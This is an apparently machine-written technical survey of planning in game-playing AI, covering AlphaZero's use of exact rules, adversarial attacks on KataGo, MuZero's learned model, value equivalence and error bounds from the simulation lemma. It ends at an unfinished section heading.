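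These searches used the exact rules on an enormous scale. In its first training run, which lasted three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations a move, or more than a trillion simulations at about 150 moves a game. Stockfish would have needed 8,864 days to compute the estimates used to train Ruoss and colleagues' network one after another. A network trained this way still draws on the search results stored in its weights when it plays without a simulator.

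The same caveat applies to Jones's exchange rate between training and search during play. His networks trained by playing against themselves with a 64-node search, so longer training also meant more queries to the rules of Hex. Replacing search during play with more training therefore shifts when the simulator is used but doesn't eliminate its use.

Removing the simulator during play shows that a trained network can choose strong moves without checking their consequences, but it doesn't show whether the network could have learned to do so without a simulator.

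Silver and colleagues came closer to testing this in the AlphaGo Zero paper. They trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in a database of human games, and used it in a similar player. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's, but AlphaGo Zero beat that player within the first 24 hours of training. Both players used the exact rules to search during play, but only AlphaGo Zero had also used them to generate its training games, and search during play did not make up for the difference. The comparison doesn't fully remove lookahead from training, however, because the people whose games were in the database had looked ahead themselves.

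GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 OpenAI language model, is a more extreme case because it learned from text, with no chess engine to supply evaluations. Ruoss and colleagues gave it the record of each game so far and had it continue. It solved 66.5% of their puzzles, more than AlphaZero's policy network did, and was rated 1,755 against other programs on Lichess. A system can therefore learn to play reasonable chess without a simulator during training or play, but this one was far weaker than the networks that learned from search.

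### Attacks on KataGo

A program that uses an exact simulator to predict the result of every move can still lose to a weak player. Wang and colleagues showed this by training adversaries to beat KataGo. Each adversary learned in the style of AlphaZero, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Besides the exact rules of Go, the adversary therefore had a good model of its opponent, which an ordinary AlphaZero search lacks.

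Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by inducing it to pass too early. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, so the adversary then passed too, and KataGo lost on points. A little lookahead should expose this trick, because a search that tries both passes reaches a finished game, which the rules score as a loss for KataGo. However, the adversary still won 88% of games against a very small search of eight simulations per move when it modelled KataGo's search in full.

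A second adversary found a weakness that search does not remove. It lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. KataGo typically gives itself a better than 99% chance of winning for most of the game, and often its estimate collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary's win rate falls as KataGo searches more, but slowly:

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
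|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 simulations | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million simulations | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million simulations | 72% | 50 |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Ten million simulations take more than an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware, and Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already well above the best human players with 4,096 simulations. The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary, which violates the assumption behind the earlier Elo calculations.

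The cause is similar to that of Leela's missed checkmates. Most simulations stop before the capture, at positions where the network wrongly evaluates the ring as safe. More search helps to the extent that more simulations reach the capture.

The problem also affects other programs, and people can exploit it themselves. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each searched 100,000 positions a move. AlphaZero's own design is vulnerable too. Wang and colleagues cite a separate attack on a replica of AlphaZero that won 90% of games when the replica did not search and 65% when it used 800 simulations.

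KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary then lost almost every game, but after further training it won 47% of games against the new network at 4,096 simulations. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo. It also tested alternating nine times between training an attacker and retraining KataGo against it. A third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

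| Defence | Attack | Defender's search per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| More such positions (May 2024) | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
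| Nine rounds of retraining | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Search helps much more against some attacks than others. Against one attacker, searching eight times as much cut the agent's loss rate from 81% to 4%, but other attackers still won about half their games or more when the agent used 65,536 simulations.

The gift attack is surprising because it depends on a rule that KataGo implements exactly. KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to recapture one, but the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. It still gave the stones away, and the attacker won 91% of the games.

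Changing the type of network did not help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against a copy of itself may rarely encounter the positions it misjudges. The simulator would have handled those positions correctly, but neither side's moves led the training games towards them.

### What survives a change of rules

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) trained AlphaZero on altered versions of chess, including one without castling, the move in which the king and a rook move together. To adapt the simulator to a new version, a programmer only has to edit the rules. The search procedure needs no change, because it works with whatever next states, legal moves and results the simulator returns. The network doesn't carry over as easily, because it learned its priors and values from games under the old rules.

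Suppose we keep a network that AlphaZero trained on ordinary chess but give the search new rules that forbid castling. Play may not get much worse, because the search removes castling from the legal moves and the network's inputs already record whether a side can still castle. However, the network would never have seen an opening position in which neither side can castle, so its estimates there might be poor.

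A new kind of move causes more trouble. If pawns could step sideways, the simulator would list these steps as legal and compute their results correctly. But the network would probably give them priors close to zero, since no pawn moved that way in its training games. A search of 800 simulations may never visit a move with such a low prior, so the program could miss a winning sideways step.

Suppose stalemate, where the player to move has no legal move but is not in check, counted as a win for the other side instead of a draw. The search would correctly score every stalemate it reached. But the network would still value many endings with a king and pawn against a lone king as draws, because stalemate lets the weaker side draw in ordinary chess. The old scoring would guide the program until the stalemate came within reach of the search. Correcting this requires training the network on games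 played under the new rules.

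## How MuZero learns a model to plan in

MuZero's search uses a neural network in place of coded game rules. AlphaZero tries a move on a copy of the board, whereas MuZero feeds the move into the network, which returns an array of numbers instead of a board position. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the network on games MuZero had played and kept most of AlphaZero's search algorithm.

### Three learned functions

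The representation function $h$ turns the program's observations into a hidden state:

$$s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

In chess, the observations are the last 100 board positions. In Atari, they are the last 32 screens and the 32 actions that led to them. The input includes the actions because an action in a video game doesn't always have a visible effect. The hidden state for chess is a stack of 256 grids, each 8 × 8, or 16,384 numbers in all.

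The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state:

$$r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$$

This is MuZero's simulator. The prediction function $f$ does the job of AlphaZero's network, except that its input is a hidden state:

$$\mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

Suppose MuZero has White at the start of a chess game, and its search considers the line e4, e5, Nf3 (each side advances its king's pawn, then White brings out a knight). The calls are

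$$s^0 = h(o), \quad r^1, s^1 = g(s^0, \text{e4}), \quad r^2, s^2 = g(s^1, \text{e5}), \quad r^3, s^3 = g(s^2, \text{Nf3}), \quad \mathbf{p}^3, v^3 = f(s^3)$$

The search builds this line over three simulations because each simulation adds one hidden state to the tree. The first simulation computes $s^1$ and runs $f$ on it to get a value and priors for Black's replies. The second looks up $s^1$ in the tree, selects e5 and computes $s^2$. The third goes one move deeper and computes $s^3$. The search then passes the value of $s^3$, $v^3$, back up the line, switching between the two players' viewpoints at each level as AlphaZero does.

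The program never stores a board with a pawn on e4. If $s^3$ encoded a position in which the knight had never moved, the search could not detect the error and would use whatever value $f$ returned.

In Atari, points arrive during play, so the search has to add predicted rewards to the value at the end of the line. Suppose three imagined actions have predicted rewards of 0, 10 and 0, and the final hidden state has a value of 50. With the discount of 0.997 that MuZero used for Atari, the line is worth

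$$0 + 0.997 \times 10 + 0.997^2 \times 0 + 0.997^3 \times 50 \approx 59.5$$

Large values would outweigh the exploration bonus in the selection rule. MuZero therefore rescales all values to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far, so researchers don't have to supply each game's maximum score.

### Training the model

MuZero saves every game it plays, including the observations, the actions, the rewards and the visit shares from each search. To train the model, the program picks a moment $t$ in a saved game, computes $s^0$ from the observations up to that moment, and then applies $g$ to the next five actions in the record. At each step it compares the three predictions with what the record contains for that step. The loss is

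$$L = c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[\, \ell_{\text{policy}}(\mathbf{p}^k, \boldsymbol{\pi}_{t+k}) + \ell_{\text{value}}(v^k, z_{t+k}) + \ell_{\text{reward}}(r^k, u_{t+k}) \,\right], \qquad K = 5$$

Each $\ell$ measures the gap between a prediction and its target. The targets are the visit shares $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the value target $z$ and the observed reward $u$. In board games, $z$ is the final result, and Schrittwieser and colleagues leave out the reward term because there are no rewards before the game ends. In Atari, $z$ is the discounted sum of the next ten real rewards plus the search's estimate of the rewards after those.

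If the recorded game went e4, e5, Nf3, Nc6, Bb5 and White eventually won, the value targets for $v^0$ to $v^5$ are +1, −1, +1, −1, +1 and −1, because the side to move alternates. Backpropagation carries an error in $v^5$ back through $f$, then all five applications of $g$, then $h$, and adjusts the weights of all three. Training therefore pushes $g$ to produce hidden states that remain useful after several applications.

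The hidden state can contain anything, in any format, provided that $f$ and $g$ can extract good policies, values and rewards from it. This loss has no term that compares $s^k$ with the board after $k$ moves. Nor does it compare $s^1$, which $g$ computed from an imagined e4, with the hidden state that $h$ would compute from the real board after e4.

The record also contains only moves that were played, so the model gets no direct training on what follows any other move. To predict that, it has to generalise from the moves it was trained on.

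### Value equivalence

A model that can't reconstruct the board may still be good enough for choosing moves. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues defined "good enough" in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and loosened the definition in *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021).

A game might have a corridor that leads to a room whose walls are red or blue with equal probability. In the room, the agent can take a gem for one point or leave it, and either choice ends the game. Whatever its color, the room is worth 1 to an agent that always takes the gem and 0 to an agent that never does.

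Now consider a model in which the room is always red. It predicts the wrong screen half the time. But with no discounting it correctly values the corridor at 1 for the first agent and 0 for the second. In the 2021 paper's terms, the model is properly value equivalent to the game for a set of policies $\Pi$ if

$$\tilde{v}_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi$$

where $\tilde{v}_\pi$ is the value of following $\pi$ in the model and $v_\pi$ is its value in the real game. The always-red model passes this test for every policy that ignores the colour. It fails for an agent that takes the gem only in red rooms, which averages half a point in the real game and a full point in the model. This is why the definition has to name a set of policies.

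The 2020 definition looks one step ahead instead of to the end of the game. It takes a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, each of which assigns a number to every state, and requires the model and the game to agree on

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right]$$

for every policy in $\Pi$ and every function $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$, where $A$ is the action that the policy chooses and $S'$ is the next state. One such function could assign 1 to red rooms and 0 to blue rooms. From the corridor, the real game then gives 0.5 and the always-red model gives 1, so the model fails, although the colour has no bearing on the score. As Grimm and colleagues proved, only a perfect model passes for all policies and all functions. The 2021 version avoids this by using only functions that are the values of actual policies.

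A properly value-equivalent model can be wrong about which moves are possible, as well as about irrelevant visual details. Grimm and colleagues show one for a small grid world with four rooms. The model allows many diagonal moves that the real grid forbids, yet every policy has the same value in both because the errors balance out.

The practical argument for such models is that a network has limited capacity. In the 2020 experiments, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models were small.

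Planning in a properly value-equivalent model is safe if the model gives the right values for every deterministic policy (one that always picks the same action in a given state), because the best policy in the model is then also the best in the real environment. MuZero's training doesn't meet this condition. Grimm and colleagues showed in 2021 that a simplified version of MuZero's loss limits the error for the policy MuZero followed while collecting its data, under an assumption about how the errors are distributed. Search is useful because it finds moves that the current policy would not have chosen, so it regularly relies on values that this result doesn't cover. When Grimm and colleagues added a loss for values under earlier policies, MuZero's median score on the 57 Atari games improved slightly.

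Unlike an exact simulator, a value-equivalent model also depends on how the game is scored, so the goal partly determines what MuZero's model represents. If the gem became worth two points in blue rooms, the always-red model would have to learn about blue rooms from scratch, because it left out blue when a room's colour didn't affect the score.

### What replaces the rules inside the search

The dynamics function replaces the first of AlphaZero's uses of the rules, computing the next position.

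AlphaZero rules out illegal moves at every node of its search tree. MuZero does so only at the root, which represents the real position, and has no replacement for this check below it, so its search can include illegal moves. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, this causes little trouble because the network quickly learns to give very low priors to moves that never occur in its training games.

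MuZero's search also doesn't check whether the game has ended. At a checkmate, it uses the network's value estimate and may continue to further moves. To keep this harmless, training treats the final position as one that no action can leave, so the network learns to keep predicting the same value. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found positions past the end of the game in MuZero's search trees for Gomoku, a game of five in a row. They were more common near the end of the game and in larger searches.

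In the earlier worked example, AlphaZero's search corrected a mistaken value because the rules scored a checkmate as 1. In MuZero, the network $f$ has to predict that 1. If $f$ doesn't predict a value close to 1 from the hidden state for the checkmate, a search that reaches the mate does little to correct the mistaken value.

A learned model needs no extra mechanism for copying and resetting states. Each hidden state is an array of numbers stored in the tree, so the search can return to an earlier one by looking it up, even if the real environment can't go back at all.

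### What the real game still supplies

MuZero depends on code that implements the rules of its games, except in the search below the root. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) wrote in *MuZero* that the program masters these games "without needing to be told the rules", and DeepMind announced it in similar terms. That description is accurate only for the search below the root.

The GitHub user Mononofu (2022) posted DeepMind's code outline for a later version of MuZero as *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero*. It has a class named `Environment` with the description "Implements the rules of the environment." The class's functions apply an action and return the observation, the legal actions, the last reward, whose turn it is and whether the game is over.

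MuZero needs the list of legal actions whenever it chooses a real move. The search excludes illegal moves at the root, so the program can't play one even if the network gives it the highest probability.

MuZero also needs real games to learn from. After it chooses a move, the game code carries out the move and returns the true next position. For each board game, Schrittwieser and colleagues used 1,000 of Google's specialised processors to play games and 16 to train the network on them.

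The true rewards also come from the game code. Without them, a board game would have no value target, and the model would have no information about winning. The program also needs to know exactly where each game ended so that it can train the network to repeat the final value.

MuZero's designers built in some knowledge of the rules. They extended the chess input from eight positions to 100 so that MuZero could predict draws correctly, and they gave the search the order of turns, which determines when it reverses the sign of a value.

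MuZero and AlphaZero both need the rules of chess to exist as code, but only AlphaZero uses that code as a simulator. MuZero is like someone who learns chess on a website that blocks illegal moves and announces the result. This person may never read the rules, but the website enforces them in every game. The person can't use the website to see what would happen after a move without playing it, and MuZero has the same limitation.

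### Results from 2019 and 2020

After a million training steps, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with both programs running 800 simulations per move. In Go, MuZero used a smaller network, with 16 blocks of layers compared with AlphaZero's 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that each application of the dynamics function $g$ may add to the analysis of a position, because the hidden state can carry forward what earlier applications computed.

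The Atari results use a human-normalised score, on which random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%:

$$\frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

In Breakout, for example, random play earned 1.72 points, the human tester 30.47 and MuZero 864, so MuZero's human-normalized score is 2,999%. The table compares MuZero with the best earlier agents, none of which used a learned model.

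| Agent | Median over 57 games | Mean | Frames of play per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 1,920.6% | 4,024.9% | 37.5 billion |
| MuZero | 2,041.1% | 4,999.2% | 20 billion |
| LASER | 431% | not given | 200 million |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 731.1% | 2,168.9% | 200 million |

MuZero beat R2D2, the previous record holder, in 42 of the 57 games. Its lead in median score was modest, and games with very high scores pulled up the mean. MuZero Reanalyze is a variant that learns more from each game by repeating its searches on old positions with the latest network. Its median score was well above LASER's after the same amount of play.

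MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester earned 4,753 points, and zero in Pitfall, where the tester earned 6,464. Both games are known for rarely awarding points. An agent that never scores has no rewards to fit, so its model can't learn which situations lead to points.

### Chance events

For a given hidden state and action, MuZero's dynamics function $g$ always returns the same next state. This suits chess but not backgammon, where the best move depends on the next roll of the dice. Because the model predicts only one future for each move, the search cannot plan a different reply to each roll.

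*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, published in 2022, introduced Stochastic MuZero to deal with this. As Schrittwieser (2022) explains in a post with the same title, the new version splits each transition in two. A first function takes the state and the action and returns an afterstate, such as the backgammon board after a player has moved but before the opponent rolls:

$$as = \varphi(s, a), \qquad \sigma, Q = \psi(as), \qquad r, s' = g(as, c)$$

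A second function, $\psi$, estimates the afterstate's value $Q$ and gives a probability $\sigma$ for each possible chance outcome. The dynamics function combines the afterstate with one outcome $c$ to produce the next state. The search tree alternates between states, where the search selects an action with AlphaZero's rule, and afterstates, where it samples an outcome from $\sigma$ because neither player controls the dice.

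The model has to learn what the chance outcomes are. During training, another network takes the observation that came next and assigns it one of 32 codes, and $\psi$ learns to predict that code. The trained model gave probability to exactly 21 outcomes in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and to only one in Go.

Stochastic MuZero played Go as well as the original MuZero. In backgammon, it beat GNUbg's Grandmaster setting, which examines several million positions per move. Mononofu's pseudocode gives Stochastic MuZero only 1,600 simulations.

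The remaining test was 2048, a puzzle in which a new tile appears at random after every move. The best earlier agents used an exact simulator of the puzzle, and Schrittwieser reports that Stochastic MuZero did better than those agents without using one. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) puts Stochastic MuZero's average score at about 510,000 points and calls this comparable to other learning algorithms. Even if its score was only comparable, the lack of an exact simulator did little to hurt its performance.

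### Learned-model agents in 2025 and 2026

Recent agents of this type mostly change one part of the design. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists Gumbel MuZero, Sampled MuZero and EfficientZero among the successors. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) builds on a combination of the Gumbel variant, which makes training more efficient, and the stochastic variant's afterstates.

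COMET, the agent in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), makes a larger change to MuZero by replacing its hidden state, a single block of numbers, with a set of slots that represent separate objects. In a game like Ms. Pac-Man, the player and each ghost could then have their own slots, and the model would predict how each changes after an action.

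## Where MuZero's learned model supports planning and where it fails

During training on Go, MuZero ran 800 simulations per move, which took about 0.1 seconds. Schrittwieser and colleagues then tested the trained program with up to 10 seconds per move, enough for about 80,000 simulations at the same speed, and compared it with AlphaZero at the same time limits. MuZero matched AlphaZero even in the longest searches, although it searched with a learned model and AlphaZero used the exact rules.

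*Demystifying MuZero Planning* reports that in small-board Go, the average search depth rises from about 15 moves with 400 simulations to 30 moves with more than 10,000. MuZero's training had checked the model's predictions against real games only five moves ahead. Errors in the model could therefore build up over many moves, but they did not visibly weaken MuZero's play.

In Atari, by contrast, MuZero gained little from longer searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it with 50 simulations per search and then varied the number across all 57 games. The average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, levelled off, and then slipped a little in much longer searches. MuZero also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network without lookahead.

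MuZero's Atari scores level off as search increases, and *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* suggests that this is because the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go. But scores would also level off if the policy network already chose good actions, leaving little for search to improve. Giving MuZero an exact simulator of the same games could help distinguish these explanations. If the model is the problem, scores should rise.

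In the Go comparison, AlphaZero and MuZero used separately trained networks, so a stronger network in MuZero could have hidden a weakness in its learned model. Any such weakness would have to be small, though, since it did not show even when the searches became a hundred times longer.

### How prediction errors compound

A learned model predicts the second step of a line of play from its own prediction of the first, so an early mistake carries into every later prediction. The simulation lemma (2002) is the standard result on how much harm this can do. It compares a policy's value in the real environment, $V^\pi$, with its value in the model, $\hat{V}^\pi$.

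Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's predicted reward is never wrong by more than $\epsilon_R$. For each state, we also compare the model's probabilities for the next state with the true ones and add up the absolute differences. If this sum is never more than $\epsilon_T$, then, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the result,

$$|V^\pi - \hat{V}^\pi| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

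The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of future steps that matter. The effect of reward errors grows in proportion to this horizon, but the effect of next-state errors grows with its square, because a longer horizon gives the model more chances to enter a wrong state and more steps in which to collect the wrong rewards from there.

For example, a model might predict every reward correctly but put 1% of its probability on the wrong next states. This makes $\epsilon_T = 0.02$, because the misplaced 1% counts once where it is missing and once where it is surplus. After $t$ steps, the model's distribution over states still overlaps with the true one by at least

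$$\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon_T}{2}\right)^t = 0.99^t$$

The overlap is at least 95% after 5 steps, 86% after 15 and 37% after 100.

Lobel and Parr showed that the original lemma overstates the damage. It effectively lets the model misplace a fresh 1% at every step, even after it has misplaced all the probability there is. By tracking the overlap instead, they derived a tighter bound, which simplifies to

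$$|V^\pi - \hat{V}^\pi| \le \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_R + \gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\epsilon_T}{2}$$

where $\delta$ is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in one step. They also proved that no smaller bound could hold for all environments and models. For the model that is wrong 1% of the time, the two versions give:

| Discount $\gamma$ | Highest possible value | Original bound | Tight bound | Tight bound as a share of the highest value |
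|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 50% |
| 0.997 | 333 | 1,108 | 256 | 77% |

With MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997, the original bound is more than three times the highest possible value, so it is uninformative. Even under the tight bound, a model that is 99% right at each step can be wrong about most of a policy's value.

In Lobel and Parr's worst case, the agent stays in one state of the real environment and gets a reward of 1 at every step. The model predicts the same, except for a 1% chance at each step of falling into a state that never gives any reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true value is 100 and the model's value is about 50. The error is so large because every mistake lowers the value and, in the model, the agent can never leave the zero-reward state.

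A planner can lose up to twice the bound, because it might underestimate the best policy and overestimate the one it chooses instead.

The lemma depends on the model's largest error over all states and actions, which nobody can measure in a large game. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a second version that uses the model's average error on data like its training data, plus a term for how much the evaluated policy differs from the policy that collected the data. Both terms grow with the square of the effective horizon, which is why some methods run their learned models for fewer than ten steps at a time.

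*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) shows where the errors matter by writing the gap as a sum:

$$V^\pi - \hat{V}^\pi = \gamma \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,\epsilon(s,a)$$

Here $d_\pi(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted, and $\epsilon(s,a)$ is the model's error in the expected value of the next state. Even large errors don't affect this sum if they occur at state-action pairs the policy never visits. Some positive and negative errors may also cancel.

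The lemma doesn't apply directly to MuZero, whose hidden states need not correspond to real states. MuZero also stops each simulation after a limited number of moves and then relies on its value estimate, so model errors build up only over those moves. Experiments are needed to measure how close MuZero comes to the worst case.

### Search during training and search during play

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, switched MuZero's search on and off separately for each of its three uses. During training, the search produces targets for the policy network to learn from and chooses the actions that generate training data. After training, it chooses actions during play.

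The experiments covered eight tasks. Ms. Pacman and Hero are Atari games, and Minipacman is a simplified Ms. Pacman with randomly generated mazes. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The other four were Go on a 9×9 board and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body: a double pendulum (Acrobot), a running cheetah and a standing humanoid. Scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

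The simplest variant looked only one step ahead to compute its learning targets and never used a deeper search. Its median score was 46.7%. The table gives the scores of the variants that used a full search in training but none during play. The scores for single tasks are rounded, and the tasks that depended most on search during play come first:

| Task | Search for targets only | Search for data only | Search for both |
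|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0% | 28% | 33% |
| 9×9 Go | 49% | 35% | 56% |
| Humanoid | 77% | 86% | 88% |
| Sokoban | 69% | 0% | 88% |
| Ms. Pacman | 46% | 58% | 92% |
| Cheetah | 89% | 76% | 95% |
| Minipacman | 68% | 105% | 97% |
| Hero | 92% | 109% | 100% |
| Median | 68.5% | 66.7% | 90.3% |

Search during play therefore added only 9.7 points to the median. By the end of training, the policy network alone already provided most of the benefit of planning, as with the searchless chess players.

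Go and Acrobot were the exceptions. In Go, MuZero won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program that plays at a strong amateur level, with search and 40% without it. In Acrobot, its score fell from 620 to 203 without search.

Training did not require deep search. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search to two steps, the policy network still learned to play reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper searches helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman but hurt in Minipacman. Similarly, Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found that MuZero could learn an effective policy in Ms. Pacman with only six simulations a move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions. An imperfect model may be good enough for training because its errors have few steps over which to compound in such short searches.

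Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same size on Ms. Pacman without search, using Q-learning, which learns the value of each action directly from experience. After the same amount of training, it scored far below MuZero. The researchers suspect that search provides better learning targets.

### An exact simulator with unreliable values

Hamrick and colleagues also ran a test that could explain the Atari result. For every task except Go, they replaced the learned model in trained MuZero agents with the environment's own simulator during play.

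The exact simulator raised scores by a median of about 2 percentage points over the standard MuZero, in searches of 25, 125 and 625 simulations. With the learned model, searches of 625 simulations lowered scores by a median of 4.7 points, possibly because the model's errors accumulated over longer sequences of moves. An inaccurate model may therefore explain why very long searches lowered scores, but it doesn't explain why longer searches helped so little, since the exact simulator barely helped either.

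This evidence is limited. Only two of the seven tasks were Atari games, and Go was left out, although lookahead during play had mattered more there than in any other task except Acrobot. The networks had also trained alongside the learned model, and an agent that used the exact simulator throughout training might have learned better policies and values.

Ms. Pacman was an exception to the pattern, as the agent's score more than doubled with the exact simulator and 625 simulations. But the simulator also gave the agent information it could not otherwise have had. Ghosts become edible for a short time, and the agent can't tell from four frames of the screen when that time will run out. The simulator tracks the time, so the search could determine whether a ghost would still be edible when Ms. Pacman reached it. Hamrick and colleagues note that a realistic learned model could not match this,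 because it has only the screen to predict from.

An exact simulator can improve play by correcting mistakes in the learned model or by revealing hidden parts of the state. Chess and Go have no hidden parts, so AlphaZero gains nothing from the latter.

Hamrick and colleagues replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which examines every action at one depth before moving to the next. Their version ignored the policy network, passed the highest value it found up the tree instead of an average, and chose the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, even when it used the exact simulator.

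A five-step search in Sokoban, the smallest case, shows what went wrong. It tries each of the game's five actions once and picks the one that leads to the highest value estimate. This player did much worse than the policy network alone, even though the exact simulator supplied the correct next state for every action.

Hamrick and colleagues blame the value estimates. The value network learned from states that MuZero reached by following its policy, so its estimates are less reliable after moves the policy rarely makes. Breadth-first search explores those moves as much as any others, then picks the move with the highest estimate, which may be high only because of an error.

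Suppose one of the five actions is clearly best, and the network values it correctly. Each of the four bad actions has a 20% chance of an estimate that is mistakenly higher. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one bad action looks best is

$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 59\%$$

A policy network that gives the best action a probability of 95% would be right far more often. MuZero's usual search uses these probabilities to avoid most bad actions, and it averages many estimates instead of relying on the highest one. Breadth-first search removed both protections, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

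As in AlphaZero, the exact simulator returned the correct next state after a bad move, but only the end of the game could show that the state was bad.

Hamrick and colleagues used Minipacman to test whether a simulator can make up for networks with too little experience. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, more search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, and then scores dropped sharply. The exact simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. But even with it, scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained on the new kind of maze, and they had begun to fall by 3,125 simulations.

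These agents could run thousands of search simulations using an exact simulator of mazes they had never seen, but their policy and value networks still limited their performance.

### Errors away from the agent's own policy

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured the errors in MuZero's model directly. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without chance events, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

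For a given state and sequence of actions, the test compares the total discounted reward in the real environment with the model's prediction. For example, if the real total for five actions in Breakout were 3 points and the model predicted 2.2, the error would be 0.8. The test does not measure whether the model reproduces the screen, which MuZero does not train it to do.

The first test used the actions that MuZero itself would choose. In all three environments, the model's error was close to zero for one or two steps and grew with the length of the sequence. It grew even though no sequence was longer than those used in training, which had ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. MuZero's model therefore fell short of value equivalence even for the policy that produced its training data.

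They then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. This matches the extra term in the second version of the simulation lemma, which grows as the policy being evaluated differs more from the one that collected the data.

Search is useful when it finds something better than the current policy, but the model is least reliable for actions that the current policy avoids. He and colleagues used models from early in training to evaluate the same agents' later, better policies, and found large errors in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. A search using an early model may therefore fail to identify a better policy even if it comes across one. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because sequences of five actions were too short to reveal a difference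 in rewards.

To see how these errors affect play, He and colleagues ran MuZero's tree search with the learned model and with the exact one. They also compared the usual search, in which the policy network guides the choice of actions, with a free search that gave every action the same prior. They replaced the value network with random playouts to isolate the model's contribution.

Free search in the learned model worked somewhat in Cart Pole, though much less well than in the exact model. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

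Guiding the search with the policy network helped to a limited extent. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a long enough search in the learned model outperformed the policy network alone, but the improvement was small compared with that from searching in the exact model. In Breakout, the search never outperformed the policy network.

The policy network's priors save time in MuZero, as they do in AlphaZero, but they also keep MuZero's search where its learned model is most accurate. He et al. tested this in Cart Pole and found that the model made smaller errors on action sequences explored with the priors than on those explored without them.

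The complete failure of free search probably overstates the problem for an ordinary MuZero agent. Random playouts consist mostly of actions that the policy would not choose, and in Lunar Lander they could extend a line to 128 steps, although the model had trained on only ten. MuZero normally stops after a few steps and uses the value network instead. He and colleagues found that search with the value network did substantially better than the policy network throughout training, including in Breakout. Some of the benefit of MuZero's search must therefore come from the value network rather than from the model's ability to predict far ahead.

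### Whether the model is a simulator or a richer representation

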